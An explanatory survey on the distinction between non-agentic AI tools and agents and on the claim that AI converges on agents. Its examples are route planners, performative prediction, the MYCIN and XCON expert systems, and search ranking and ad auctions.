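# Non-agentic AI tools and the claim that AI converges on agents

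## What separates a tool from an agent

Most of the AI that people have used since the 1970s answers questions, sorts items or makes predictions. A medical classifier estimates the chance that a scan shows a tumor, a search engine ranks web pages, and a translation program returns a sentence in another language. A person reads the output and decides what to do. Some systems also act. A driverless taxi steers itself, and a coding assistant with access to a computer can edit files and run programs without anyone approving each step. Writers on AI usually call the classifier a tool and the taxi an agent.

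The convergence claim holds that AI systems tend to become agents, whatever technique or purpose they start from. The title of Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* expresses this idea. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives three reasons to expect pressure toward agents: planning toward objectives is useful, the most efficient way to build a capable system may produce a planner, and planning may emerge in sophisticated systems whether or not anyone wants it.

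Tools in wide use seem to count against the claim that AI converges on agents. Search engines and route planners have only given answers for decades, and if acting were much more valuable than advising, competition should have turned them into agents by now. One reply is that for most of that time nobody knew how to build a competent agent. Carlsmith thought the predominance of tools in 2021 was partly a result of what engineers could then build and partly a possible clue to which systems would matter most in the economy. Also, some of the systems counted as tools may not be tools. A video site's recommender only ranks videos, but it learns from what viewers do next, and whether that makes it an agent depends on how "agent" is defined.

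A tool, in what follows, is an AI system that returns an answer, score or ranking and leaves the choice of action to a person. An agent selects and carries out actions in order to bring about some outcome. Three separate questions lie inside that contrast:

- **Execution:** who carries out the action?
- **Feedback:** does the output change the system's later inputs?
- **Horizon:** does the objective cover future states of the world?

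Definitions of an agent differ in what they require. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven. One requires only that an agent sense and act, another that it act "so as to affect what it senses in the future", and a third that it make steady progress toward goals over an extended period.

### One route planner, several uses

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as his example of a tool, in a passage reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. A route planner is a good test case because the same routine can be used in very different systems.

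The routine treats the road network as a graph. Each stretch of road is a node, and each permitted turn is a link. Each move from one stretch to the next has a score *r*, which is zero or negative and acts as a penalty. A route's score is the sum of these, *r*(s₀, s₁) + *r*(s₁, s₂) + … , and a search procedure returns the route with the highest sum. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a version that covers about 200 million road segments. Its scores depend on factors such as predicted travel time, distance, road surface and speed limit. Google can compute and store the scores in advance, so a driver's request requires only a fast search.

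Such a routine can display its best routes on a phone. It can also pass the best route to a controller that steers a car, or steer the car itself and learn from the record of each trip. The scoring code can be the same on the phone and in the car.

The phone and the car differ in execution, since a driver turns the wheel in one and a machine in the other. The agent is the whole car, and the scorer inside it is the same component as before. Carlsmith gives the example of a company that automates its chief executive's planning with four models: one predicts earnings, another proposes plans, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides them into tasks. The combination pursues the company's earnings, although none of the four models does so alone. Putting a human in the chain doesn't settle whether the system is an agent. Carlsmith notes that if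 the person's part does not constrain what the whole system does, it may make no difference whether a person or a machine performs it. A driver who obeys every direction in an unfamiliar city comes close to this case.

Feedback can be hard to keep out of a tool, because even a program that only displays routes can change the traffic it later has to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the mathematics of predictions that alter what they predict, and one of its examples is a navigation app after a concert. The app recommends the fastest road, the crowd takes it, and the road is no longer the fastest. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulates this sort of effect in Florence, Milan and Rome, using routes from commercial services and raising the share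 of drivers who follow them from zero to 100 percent. When all drivers followed them, the number of road segments in use fell by up to 14 percent. The simulated services worked from typical traffic and could not react to the jams their own advice caused, so the real effect may be smaller.

### How the planner learns

The simplest way to get the scores is supervised learning, which means training a model to reproduce known correct answers. For example, engineers can give a model the road and the hour for a million past trips and adjust it until its predicted travel times match the recorded ones. Google's researchers used drivers' choices as the answers, adjusting the scores over 110 million recorded trips until the best-scoring route resembled the one the driver had taken. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a good road as private because of a gate that never closes, and the model learned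 from the trips to offset the error. Worldwide, the share of routes that matched the driver's exactly rose from about 43 percent under hand-tuned penalties to about 50 percent. The trips came from people using the app's navigation mode, so some of the recorded choices presumably show drivers following the app's own earlier advice. This tool has a closed loop, meaning that its outputs change the data it later learns from.

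Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that raise a reward summed over time. Nobody supplies the right action. The reward arrives after the system has acted, and, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses in its comparison with supervised learning, the actions affect future data. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard form. At each moment *t* the system is in a state s, a policy π picks an action a, and the environment returns a reward R and a new state. A policy is simply the rule by which a system maps what it observes to what it does. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total:

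V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

The terms used to describe a system are a poor guide to what it is. Google's routing method is called inverse reinforcement learning because it infers a reward from behavior, but according to a footnote in the paper, the task reduces to supervised classification with each possible route as a category.

A myopic objective counts only the immediate result of each output. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the ordinary objective, in which an action earns its own reward plus all later rewards, each multiplied by a further factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1. Setting γ to 0 leaves only the action's own reward. Whether an objective is myopic then depends on what counts as one step. In *MONA*, a step ends when a reward arrives, or when the environment responds in a way to which the policy could adapt. By that standard,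 displaying a complete forty-minute route is a single step. The calculation covers the next forty minutes, but the objective is myopic because nothing the driver or the traffic does afterwards affects the score. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes generating a plan from planning in pursuit of an objective.

An example with invented numbers shows what a longer horizon changes. Suppose 2,000 cars leave the concert. The main road takes 25 minutes however many cars use it, and a country lane takes 15 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars. A planner that scores each request against the traffic before the rush sends everyone down the lane, and the trip takes 35 minutes. A planner rewarded for reducing the total time of all the trips sends 500 cars down the lane, which then takes 20 minutes, and 1,500 along the main road. The average drops to 23.75 minutes, but 1,500 drivers get a slower route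 than the lane would have been. The second planner has started to manage traffic, even though it only recommends routes.

Current route planners handle each request separately. According to *Three Pillars Towards Next-Generation Routing System* (2024), which proposes to change this, they optimize each route for predicted traffic but don't update the prediction to reflect the routes they recommend. Those routes affect real traffic, but the planners don't optimize for that effect.

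Kehrenberg and colleagues give that gap an exact form. Let D(θ) be the data that arise once a model with parameters θ is in use, and let Risk(θ, D) be the model's average error on data D. Engineers who keep retraining on fresh data will, if the functions are smooth enough, reach a *performatively stable* model:

θ_PS = argmin over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ_PS))

This model is the best available predictor of the world its own deployment produced. The data stay fixed during the search, so no candidate can score better by changing the world. A *performatively optimal* model instead minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ)). The data change with the candidate, so a model can score well by making drivers easier to predict. Deploying either model changes the data, but only the optimal model's objective takes that change into account.

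Short-sighted training does not guarantee short-sighted behavior. Farquhar and colleagues point to language models, which learn to predict one word-fragment at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) adds that when a company keeps retraining a myopic recommender, the effective horizon may be the longest one among the metrics the company optimizes. Similarly, if a mapping company keeps whichever version of its route scorer brings drivers back a month later, the selection process optimizes over a month, even though each version scores one route at a time. This cycle of testing, selecting and retraining is called the outer loop, to distinguish it from the computation of any one model. How much influence it produces in practice was an open question when the paper appeared.

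### Agency as a matter of degree

The three questions come apart even within one family of route planners.

| Use of the route scorer | Execution | Feedback | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays the best route for each request | Driver | Yes, through traffic, once many drivers follow it | Nothing after the display |
| Displays routes that cut total travel time | Driver | Yes, through traffic | All the trips |
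| Steers a car | Machine | Yes, as the car moves | One trip, until arrival |
| Steers, and refits travel times by supervised learning | Machine | Yes, including the training data | One trip, until arrival |
| Steers a fleet, and learns by reinforcement from every later trip | Machine | Yes, including the training data | All later trips |

The top row is clearly a tool and the bottom row an agent. For the rows between them, the three answers are more informative than either term. Mixed cases are just as common outside traffic. An email filter, for example, executes, because it moves junk to a folder without anyone's approval, but its objective is only to label the message.

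Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reach a similar result by rating systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (how far a system can change its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, gets 3 for autonomy but 1 for efficacy, since it affects only the game. ChatGPT-3.5, a chat assistant without access to other software, gets 2 for both autonomy and efficacy, because it affects the world through the people who read its answers. Waymo's driverless car gets 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, but only 2 for generality, where ChatGPT-3.5 gets 3. These ratings don't put the systems in a single order from tool to agent. Efficacy is also a questionable criterion because it measures consequences, and an adviser who gains millions of listeners has more effect but is still only giving advice.

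In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) also treat agency as a matter of degree. They point out that a user can turn a non-agentic system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do, acting on the answer and reporting back. Carlsmith goes further and does not require an agent to be able to execute its plans. Under the definition in Carlsmith's report, a system that can only answer questions is still an agent if it plans in pursuit of objectives. That definition counts more of today's tools as agents than the definitions used here do.

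### What a tool is worth

The case against convergence also assumes that tools account for most of the value AI has produced so far. Deployed value, the worth of systems in use, can be measured in several ways, and these measures can rank the same system very differently.

Revenue is the easiest measure to find, and it reflects what somebody paid, but it misses whatever a company gives away. A free route planner may make money through advertising or by making a phone more attractive, and the accounts rarely show how much it contributed. Cost savings cover tools that a firm builds for itself and never sells, but they depend on a guess, often the firm's own, at what it would otherwise have spent. They also leave out work that nobody would have attempted without the tool. User counts show how many people use a tool, but they count someone who checks one route a year the same as a courier who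 follows directions all day.

Benefit to users is closest to the ordinary meaning of "worth", but it is the hardest to measure because it requires comparing the same people's lives with and without the tool. Even a sound comparison can leave out the effects on everyone else. Cornacchia and colleagues cite a Google simulation of Salt Lake City in which the company's routing cut average travel time by 6.5 percent. Their own simulations, which track carbon dioxide emissions, show that the benefits of routing services may not grow with the number of users. In heavy traffic, the services reduced emissions when few drivers used them. As more drivers used them in Rome, several services raised emissions by as much as 9.1 percent above the level with no service. In Milan, some still cut emissions by about a fifth at full adoption.

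A comparison of what tools and agents earn can depend on whether we count whole products or their components. A driverless taxi counts as an agent, but its route scorer and the model that recognizes pedestrians would each count as a tool on its own. The same fare could therefore be credited to an agent or to tools.

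## Expert systems from MYCIN and XCON to today's rule engines

An expert system is a program that reasons with if-then rules taken from human specialists. Universities developed the method in the 1970s and companies invested heavily in it during the 1980s, so expert systems are among the oldest examples in the case against convergence on agents. MYCIN, one of the two best-known systems described here, recommended antibiotics about as well as specialists did, but doctors never used it in routine care. XCON, the other, worked out how to assemble made-to-order computers, and within a few years the company that sold them ran almost every order through it.

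### How MYCIN reasoned

MYCIN helped doctors choose antibiotics for bacteria in the blood and, later, for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Treatment often must start before a laboratory identifies the organism, so the doctor has to judge which organisms are likely and pick drugs that work against them. A simplified rule of the kind MYCIN used might be: if the bacteria are rod-shaped and do not hold a standard dye, and the patient has a urinary infection, then there is evidence of strength 0.6 that the organism is *E. coli*.

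MYCIN started from a possible conclusion, such as *E. coli*, and worked backward, a procedure called backward chaining. It collected every rule that bore on that conclusion and checked each rule's conditions. The patient's data might already settle some of them. Others could be conclusions of further rules, whose conditions the program checked in the same way. For example, a urinary infection might follow from a rule about urine cultures. When no rule could settle a condition, the program asked the doctor. *R1* (McDermott, 1980), a report on the program that became XCON, notes that the chain eventually leads back to the patient's data, which confirm the hypothesis or count against it.

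Medical evidence is seldom conclusive, so each conclusion carried a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors *x* and *y*, the combined factor is:

*x* + *y*(1 − *x*)

Suppose one rule supports *E. coli* at 0.6 and another at 0.5. The first leaves a gap of 0.4 below certainty and the second closes half of it, so the result is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. A third rule at 0.5 would raise it to 0.9. The order of the rules doesn't matter, because the formula equals 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*), and the total never exceeds 1. But the formula assumes that each rule adds independent evidence, so 0.8 is too high if both rules depend on the same urine test.

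MYCIN's builders called its backward reasoning "goal-directed", which makes it sound like an agent's. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, their account of why the program never reached the clinic, explains that they chose this method largely to avoid having to interpret free text. The program would have had to do so if doctors had begun by describing the patient in their own words. Working backward let it control the dialogue and ask narrow questions that took one or two words to answer.

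The goal in MYCIN's "goal-directed" reasoning is a fact to establish, such as the identity of an organism. MYCIN reached that goal as soon as it had an answer, whatever happened to the patient afterwards. Its rules accounted for allergies, kidney function and other drug risks, but only as standards for a good prescription. The doctor decided whether to follow the advice, and MYCIN did not adjust its rules to the results. Even Carlsmith's broad definition of an agent requires planning in pursuit of an objective, whereas MYCIN's search ended with the advice.

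### Ten cases of meningitis

An early test of MYCIN on blood infections gave encouraging results, but the judges knew which advice came from the program. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) removed that source of bias in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial case. MYCIN and eight people each prescribed treatment from written summaries of the cases. The eight were five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. They could consult any reference book and take as long as they liked. The treatment the hospital had actually given was the tenth set of prescriptions.

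Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions. They saw the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and did not know that a computer had written any of them. Each specialist first recorded their own treatment, then rated every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable.

| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
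|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty member | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Hospital's actual treatment | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Mean of five faculty members | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. A statistical test found significant differences among the ten prescribers as a group, though the student's low score may account for much of that. It is safer to conclude that MYCIN performed about as well as the specialists. No prescriber scored near 100 percent, because the evaluators disagreed. In one case, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as four evaluators had. The other four rated the prescription unacceptable because they wanted a second drug added.

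MYCIN also recommended few drugs. Like MYCIN, the hospital's doctors never missed a treatable organism, but in eight of the ten cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those eight a single drug or none would have been enough. Yu and colleagues judged only prescriptions on paper. They did not test whether patients would do better if their doctors consulted MYCIN, and they left open whether doctors would accept it.

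### Why doctors never used it

By the time the study appeared, MYCIN's builders had stopped developing it. From late 1978 they kept the program only for demonstrations and student projects. Some of their reasons were common in research: two of the infectious-disease experts were leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the team wanted to try new ideas on a new program. MYCIN was fully operational, and the builders thought a clinical test would have taken relatively little extra work, but they didn't run one because they expected doctors to reject the program.

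To consult MYCIN about an antibiotic, a doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions, many about lab results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour. Most doctors were content with how they chose antibiotics, so they had little reason to put up with the delay. Within five years, a new class of antibiotics had also changed the treatment of several common infections, but nobody had updated MYCIN's rules, so some of its advice was out of date.

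The group designed its next program, ONCOCIN, around these problems. It dealt with experimental chemotherapy, where doctors must follow long written protocols. Stanford's cancer clinic began limited use in May 1981. Doctors there already filled in a paper form at each visit, and ONCOCIN replaced it with a form on a screen. They could enter results in any order and leave most blanks empty. As they typed, a second program reasoned forward from the entries and usually had a treatment plan ready by the time they finished. A session took five to seven minutes.

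Doctors could accept ONCOCIN's plan or change it. At first the program asked them to justify even tiny dose changes, such as one that let a patient take a more convenient pill. Its builders then set a range for each drug within which the program would accept changes without asking, and they stopped it from interrupting doctors with extra questions. One of the most popular additions was a small printer that produced a note of the visit, which saved doctors from dictating one. The researchers also began work on a version that would comment on the doctor's own plan, and only on request. In this clinic, users pushed the program toward less intrusive advice and toward doing more of the paperwork.

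*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* still described ONCOCIN as an exception to the clinic's daily routine. MYCIN never reached even that limited use. However well it performed against the Stanford faculty, its deployed value was close to zero, which makes it weak evidence that tools capture value.

### A computer order, step by step

XCON configured computer orders for Digital Equipment Corporation, which let its customers choose from hundreds of parts, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Employees known as technical editors had to check that the parts on each order would work together, find out what was missing and draw a plan for assembly. Digital tried several times to automate the job with conventional programs and failed. In December 1978, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began work on a rule-based program that he called R1 and Digital called XCON.

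XCON used forward chaining, starting from the customer's order rather than from a possible answer as MYCIN did. It first put the ordered parts into a working memory, a list of current facts. In each cycle, it found the rules whose conditions matched facts on the list, picked one and carried it out. This changed the list, so other rules could then match. If two rules matched and one was a special case of the other, XCON used the special case.

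McDermott's report on R1 (XCON) follows one customer's order for a VAX-11/780, a computer that filled several cabinets, with extra memory, disk and tape drives, a printer and two terminals. XCON first unpacked the bundles into separate parts and checked that their voltages agreed. It then filled the processor cabinets, placed smaller modules in expansion cabinets, assigned the panels, laid out the machine on the floor and chose the cables. The program fired rules about 1,250 times before it began to print its results.

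XCON combined general and specific rules when it configured power supplies. Under a general rule, it put an available power supply next to any module that needed one. For unibus adaptors, which connect slower devices to the main machine, a more specific rule required a particular voltage regulator, the H7101. Another rule added an H7101 to the order if none was available. The sample order contained two unibus adaptors but only one H7101, so XCON added a second.

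Disk drives caused a bigger problem because the order included ten drives of one type but only one controller for them, which could handle eight. XCON connected eight drives and listed the other two as unconfigured, with a note suggesting that the customer had forgotten a second controller.

XCON seldom had to undo a step. McDermott examined 20 orders and found the program's first arrangement of the smaller modules acceptable for 18 of them. The other two took three attempts each. Human configurers, especially new ones, backtracked more often because they made decisions in the wrong order. XCON produced a detailed plan, but mostly by recognizing the next permissible step, with very little comparison of alternatives.

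### Growth, errors and upkeep

XCON's first version had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. By September 1979 it had tripled in size, mostly to handle exceptions. Digital's experts had assured McDermott that they had told him everything relevant, but when they saw the output, they asked how the program could have done that. In *The Formative Years*, his 1981 history of the project, McDermott estimates that XCON needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task.

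XCON's measured accuracy varied by period and method. In late 1979, six experts checked its work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, most in details finer than human configurers worked out. The next 300 or so orders produced only nine unacceptable configurations. Then more factories began using the program. From May to December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders, although Digital had expected at least 90 percent to be right.

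These reports overstate XCON's errors. McDermott sorted the problems into five classes of roughly equal size, and two of them were mistakes in the data people entered and misunderstandings by the person reporting. If each report concerned one problem, the program's own rules and parts database were at fault in about 24 percent of orders. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, according to Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

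This improvement depended on human work. Digital planned a group of 12 to collect data on parts, maintain the rules and fit the program into the company's procedures. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit, 1984), an insider's account, reports that XCON had about 750 rules when Digital received it in 1980 and 2,500 four years later, although a rewrite in 1980 briefly cut the total to about 500. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. The maintenance burden kept growing because each new product could make old rules wrong. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) cites estimates of as many as 6,000 rules and a Digital estimate that 40 to 50 percent of the product knowledge changed every year. Digital eventually developed a new rule language to make the program easier to edit.

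### How much XCON decided

XCON came close to deciding the layout of the machine. At first, the technical editor who had previously configured VAX-11/780 orders checked each of its diagrams before technicians used them. By 1984, XCON was configuring all the VAX-11 systems that Digital manufactured in the United States, and Polit called it an integral part of manufacturing. Technicians still assembled the machines, but their job was to carry out XCON's plan. This is close to Carlsmith's case in which a person's part does not constrain what the whole system does.

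Digital automated a purchasing decision that belonged to the customer, and later had to give it back. About 20 percent of orders arrived incomplete, and the early XCON added the missing parts, a feature Digital had wanted from the start. In July 1980, however, a factory manager complained that it made the program less useful. When an order was incomplete, the factory built what it could and asked the customer whether to add the missing parts or ship the leftover ones as spares, but XCON's diagrams showed a machine the customer had not yet agreed to buy. McDermott and two Digital engineers changed the program so that it noted the missing parts, then configured the order again without the parts that depended on them.

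Digital also extended the technique to sales with XSEL, a companion program that helped salespeople select parts to suit a customer's needs. XSEL then passed the order and any special requirements to XCON, but the process still began with a salesperson and a customer.

XCON was a tool with unusual authority over a narrow task, though it gives a mixed result on the three questions that separate tools from agents. Technicians carried out the physical work but had little discretion over the layout. Feedback reached the program only after people had read the problem reports and rewritten the rules. Its horizon was limited to the order it was processing, and no rule favored configurations that would bring the customer back or sell more disk drives.

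### Twenty-five million or forty

XCON is the best evidence that an expert system could save a company a lot of money, but accounts differ on how much. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that XCON configured almost every Digital computer and saved the company $25 million a year, and Middlesex University gives the same amount. A blog post, *The AI That Saved a Company $40 Million a Year*, puts the savings in 1986 at an estimated $40 million.

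The two figures may not measure the same thing. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989), a retrospective by Digital employees Barker and O'Connor, covers a decade of work on a whole set of configuration programs. An estimate for the set would be higher than one for XCON alone, and writers could easily have attached it to XCON because it was the most famous program. The figures may also differ in whether they subtract maintenance costs, which were large and rising.

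A rough calculation makes the lower figure believable. If XCON processed its 80,000 orders over about seven years, $25 million a year comes to around $2,200 an order, or less in later years if the volume grew. These machines often had a hundred or more parts, and six to nine months could pass between order and assembly. A missing controller noticed only then would delay an expensive sale. Tens of millions of dollars a year is a reasonable estimate, but the sources don't support a more exact one.

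### Rules after the bust

XCON's success encouraged many imitators. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) estimates that investment in expert systems reached about $1 billion in 1985 alone. Even if XCON, the most celebrated system, saved $40 million a year, that is much less than the investment. A full comparison would also include the savings at firms such as IBM, General Electric and General Motors, which built systems for their own use.

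The boom ended in the late 1980s. Expert systems gave unreliable answers at the edge of what their rules covered, and they could not learn. Several companies had sold "shells", rule interpreters with no knowledge in them, but customers wanted finished systems for their own industries, because gathering the knowledge was the main expense. Ordinary workstations overtook the specialized computers that ran the software. Senator adds that these programs often handled only a small part of a professional's job. Diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's day, so even a perfect diagnostic program would not save much time.

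Customers complained that expert systems made errors and were hard to maintain, not that the systems could only advise. Letting the programs act on their own conclusions would have made the errors more harmful. Decades of commercial use did not turn rule-based programs into systems with goals of their own, which counts against the claim that every AI technique converges on agents. It is much weaker evidence about systems that can learn and handle unfamiliar situations, because expert systems were poor candidates for agency to begin with.

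Senator's main historical argument is that the technique survived as a component of other software. Large companies ran on databases, where many employees might handle parts of the same transaction over several days, and a separate AI program was hard to fit into that work. Oracle and other vendors therefore added rule processing to their database systems. Conference records also suggest that practical use outlasted academic interest. By Senator's count, 37 of the 159 papers at an annual conference on deployed AI applications from 1989 to 1996 had "expert" in their titles. Over the same years, "expert system" disappeared from paper titles at the main research conference.

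OPS5, the language used for later versions of XCON, led to a commercial product called ART, which influenced CLIPS, a rule language from NASA. Drools, an open-source engine for business rules, uses a matching method descended from the one Charles Forgy developed for the OPS languages. Forgy's method made large rule sets practical because the time per cycle hardly depended on the number of rules.

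Product configurators are the closest successors to XCON. Wright and colleagues describe PROSE, a configurator AT&T used for telephone equipment. One product had perhaps 100,000 or more configurations and could cost over a million dollars. PROSE replaced most of the if-then rules with structured descriptions of the products, so the software could detect contradictions when engineers updated the descriptions. AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's, and keeping the descriptions current was still a central problem.

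PROSE also automated more of the ordering process. Before AT&T introduced it, a manually prepared specification generally took seven to fourteen days to reach the factory. With PROSE, an employee could send a valid order to the factory at the push of a button, and the program could also start the billing. It gave sales consultants price quotes in a few minutes, which they used to explore options with customers, and it checked configurations that customers had worked out themselves. Wright and colleagues describe a program that produced or checked one valid configuration at a time, so automating the paperwork did not require a broader objective.

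Hospital alerts apply the same approach to medicine. MYCIN already checked its recommendations against a patient's age, pregnancy and liver disease. A modern record system can run a similar check when a doctor orders a drug. If the patient's record lists an allergy to it, a warning appears, and the doctor cancels the order or overrides the warning. The rule is much simpler than MYCIN's chains of inference, but the doctor doesn't have to start a consultation or retype lab results. Having to do that kept MYCIN out of the wards. Alerts that appear too often or for trivial reasons can still irritate doctors, as ONCOCIN's demands for justification did.

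The value of all these rules today is hard to estimate. Senator's examples of where the technique ended up are good evidence that it survived, but they don't show how much it is worth. A rule engine inside a database or a hospital record system rarely has its own revenue, and its benefits are hard to separate from those of the surrounding software.

Many embedded rules also act without anyone's approval. A bank's rule can decline a card payment that exceeds a limit, and a retailer's can reorder a product when stock falls below 50 units. Like email filters, these rules act, but they don't choose their actions by predicting the results. Until an employee changes it, the stock rule places the same order whether the product is selling well or about to be discontinued.

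## Search engines and classifiers

Expert systems depended on rules that people wrote and updated, whereas search engines and classifiers rely mostly on data, such as the links between web pages, the results people click and the emails they mark as junk. A search engine scores pages by how well they match a query, and a classifier assigns an input to a category or gives the probability that it belongs there. Many of these outputs now trigger an action before anyone sees them, so these programs are a good test of what happens when a company connects a tool to an automatic action.

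### PageRank

Early search engines ranked pages largely by the words on them, so the owner of a page could improve its position by repeating a popular word. Google's founders added links as evidence. In 1998 Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, presented Google as a Stanford prototype with a database of at least 24 million pages. Its best-known ingredient, PageRank, counts a link as a vote for the page it points to. A vote is worth more if it comes from a page that itself ranks highly. The PageRank of a page A is:

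PR(A) = (1 − *d*) + *d* × [ PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ) ]

T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, C(T) is the number of links on page T, and *d* is a constant, usually 0.85. Each page therefore divides its rank equally among its links, and even a page with no incoming links has a rank of 0.15.

Take a web of three pages. A city guide links to a blog and to a museum, the blog links to the museum, and the museum links to the guide. The formula gives three equations:

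guide = 0.15 + 0.85 × museum

blog = 0.15 + 0.85 × guide/2

museum = 0.15 + 0.85 × (guide/2 + blog)

Each rank depends on the others, so the computer starts every page at 1 and applies the equations repeatedly. After one round the guide has 1, the blog 0.575 and the museum 1.425. In the next round the museum's higher rank raises the guide to 1.36, and the blog's lower rank reduces the museum to 1.06. The values settle at 1.16 for the guide, 0.64 for the blog and 1.19 for the museum. The guide and the blog each have one incoming link, but the guide ranks higher because its link comes from the top-ranked page, which links to nothing else.

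The ranks also describe where a person would spend time if they wandered the web at random, following a link 85 percent of the time and otherwise jumping to any page. They would spend about 39 percent of their time on the guide, 21 percent on the blog and 40 percent on the museum.

A page's PageRank is the same for every query, so Google had to combine it with a measure of how well the page matched the words in the search. The person searching then chose what to open. The formula took the web's links as given, but the ranking still changed them, because businesses began to buy and trade links to raise their positions. Google's engineers then had to find ways to discount those links.

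### Rankings learned from clicks

Unlike links, which record what web writers found worth pointing to, clicks record what searchers chose. In the US government's antitrust case against Google, the company's search executive Pandu Nayak testified in 2023 about Navboost, a part of the ranking system that draws on about 13 months of searches and clicks.

Raw click counts are misleading because people look at the top of the page first. Suppose that 90 of every 100 searchers look at the first result and 18 click it, while only 30 look at the fourth and 9 click it. The first result gets twice as many clicks, but only 20 percent of the people who saw it clicked, compared with 30 percent for the fourth, so the fourth result is probably better. Engineers can also compare results within a single search. If someone skips the first two results and clicks the third, that gives two training examples, one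 ranking the third result above the first and one ranking it above the second. Fitting a model to millions of such pairs is ordinary supervised learning.

Ranking by clicks creates a stronger feedback loop than ranking by links. A page that nobody sees gets no clicks, so yesterday's ranking affects the evidence for today's, as it does in social media feeds. Search companies can weaken this loop by occasionally moving a lower result up to see how people respond. Clicks are also an imperfect sign of quality, since a misleading title attracts clicks from people who return to the results a few seconds later. Whether someone stays on the page is a better sign, and paid raters provide a check that doesn't depend on clicks. All these measures still concern how well the results served one search.

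### The ad auction

Search engines use a similar prediction to rank the ads beside the ordinary results. An engine that charges advertisers per click earns nothing from an ad nobody clicks, so it ranks ads by the bid multiplied by the predicted probability of a click. An ad with a bid of $2 and a click probability of 0.03 is worth 6 cents each time it appears. An ad with a bid of $1 and a probability of 0.08 is worth 8 cents, so it ranks higher despite the lower bid.

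In the classic form of this auction, the winner pays just enough per click to stay ahead. The winning ad must bring in at least 6 cents per showing, so the price per click is $0.06 ÷ 0.08 = $0.75. Google also considers the quality of the ad and the page it links to in its version.

One standard way to predict the click is logistic regression. The model adds up weights for features of the query, the ad and the setting, and converts the total *z* into a probability:

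*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A total of −3.5 gives a probability of about 0.03. If the ad contains the exact product name from the query and that feature has a weight of 1.06, the total rises to −2.44 and the probability to 0.08. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions match recorded clicks.

Ordinary search results only need to be in the right order, but an ad auction uses the probability itself. If the true probability for the winning ad were 0.05, the ad would be worth 5 cents per showing and should have lost. Such errors, when systematic, cost the search engine money and lead it to overcharge or undercharge advertisers.

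The whole process takes a fraction of a second, and nobody approves the placement, the price or the charge. The click model is a tool because it only outputs a probability, but the auction that uses it takes actions. The system also forms a closed loop, since only the ads that win produce new click data, but the basic calculation covers only the value of one showing, not what the user does next week.

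Software on the advertiser's side plans further ahead. Google's automated bidding lets a shop set a goal, such as getting as many sales as possible within a budget, and then chooses a bid for each auction. Money spent in the morning is not available in the evening, so a good bidder has to consider later auctions with each bid. The software is a narrow agent because it bids without approval, adjusts to results and works toward a total over time. The auctions it bids in depend on a tool's predictions.

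### Written answers and errands

For about 25 years a search returned mainly a list of links. In May 2024 Google began placing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above the links for users in the United States. The ordinary ranking system still finds relevant pages, and the model uses them to write an answer with links to its sources. AI Mode, which Google opened to all American users in 2025, splits a complicated question into several simultaneous searches and combines the results. The user can then ask a follow-up question.

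A search engine that answers with an AI summary is still a tool, but it chooses and compares pages for the user. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source inside the summary in 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. Some of the gap between 8 and 15 percent may come from the kinds of questions that trigger summaries, since people who want a quick fact have less reason to click anyway.

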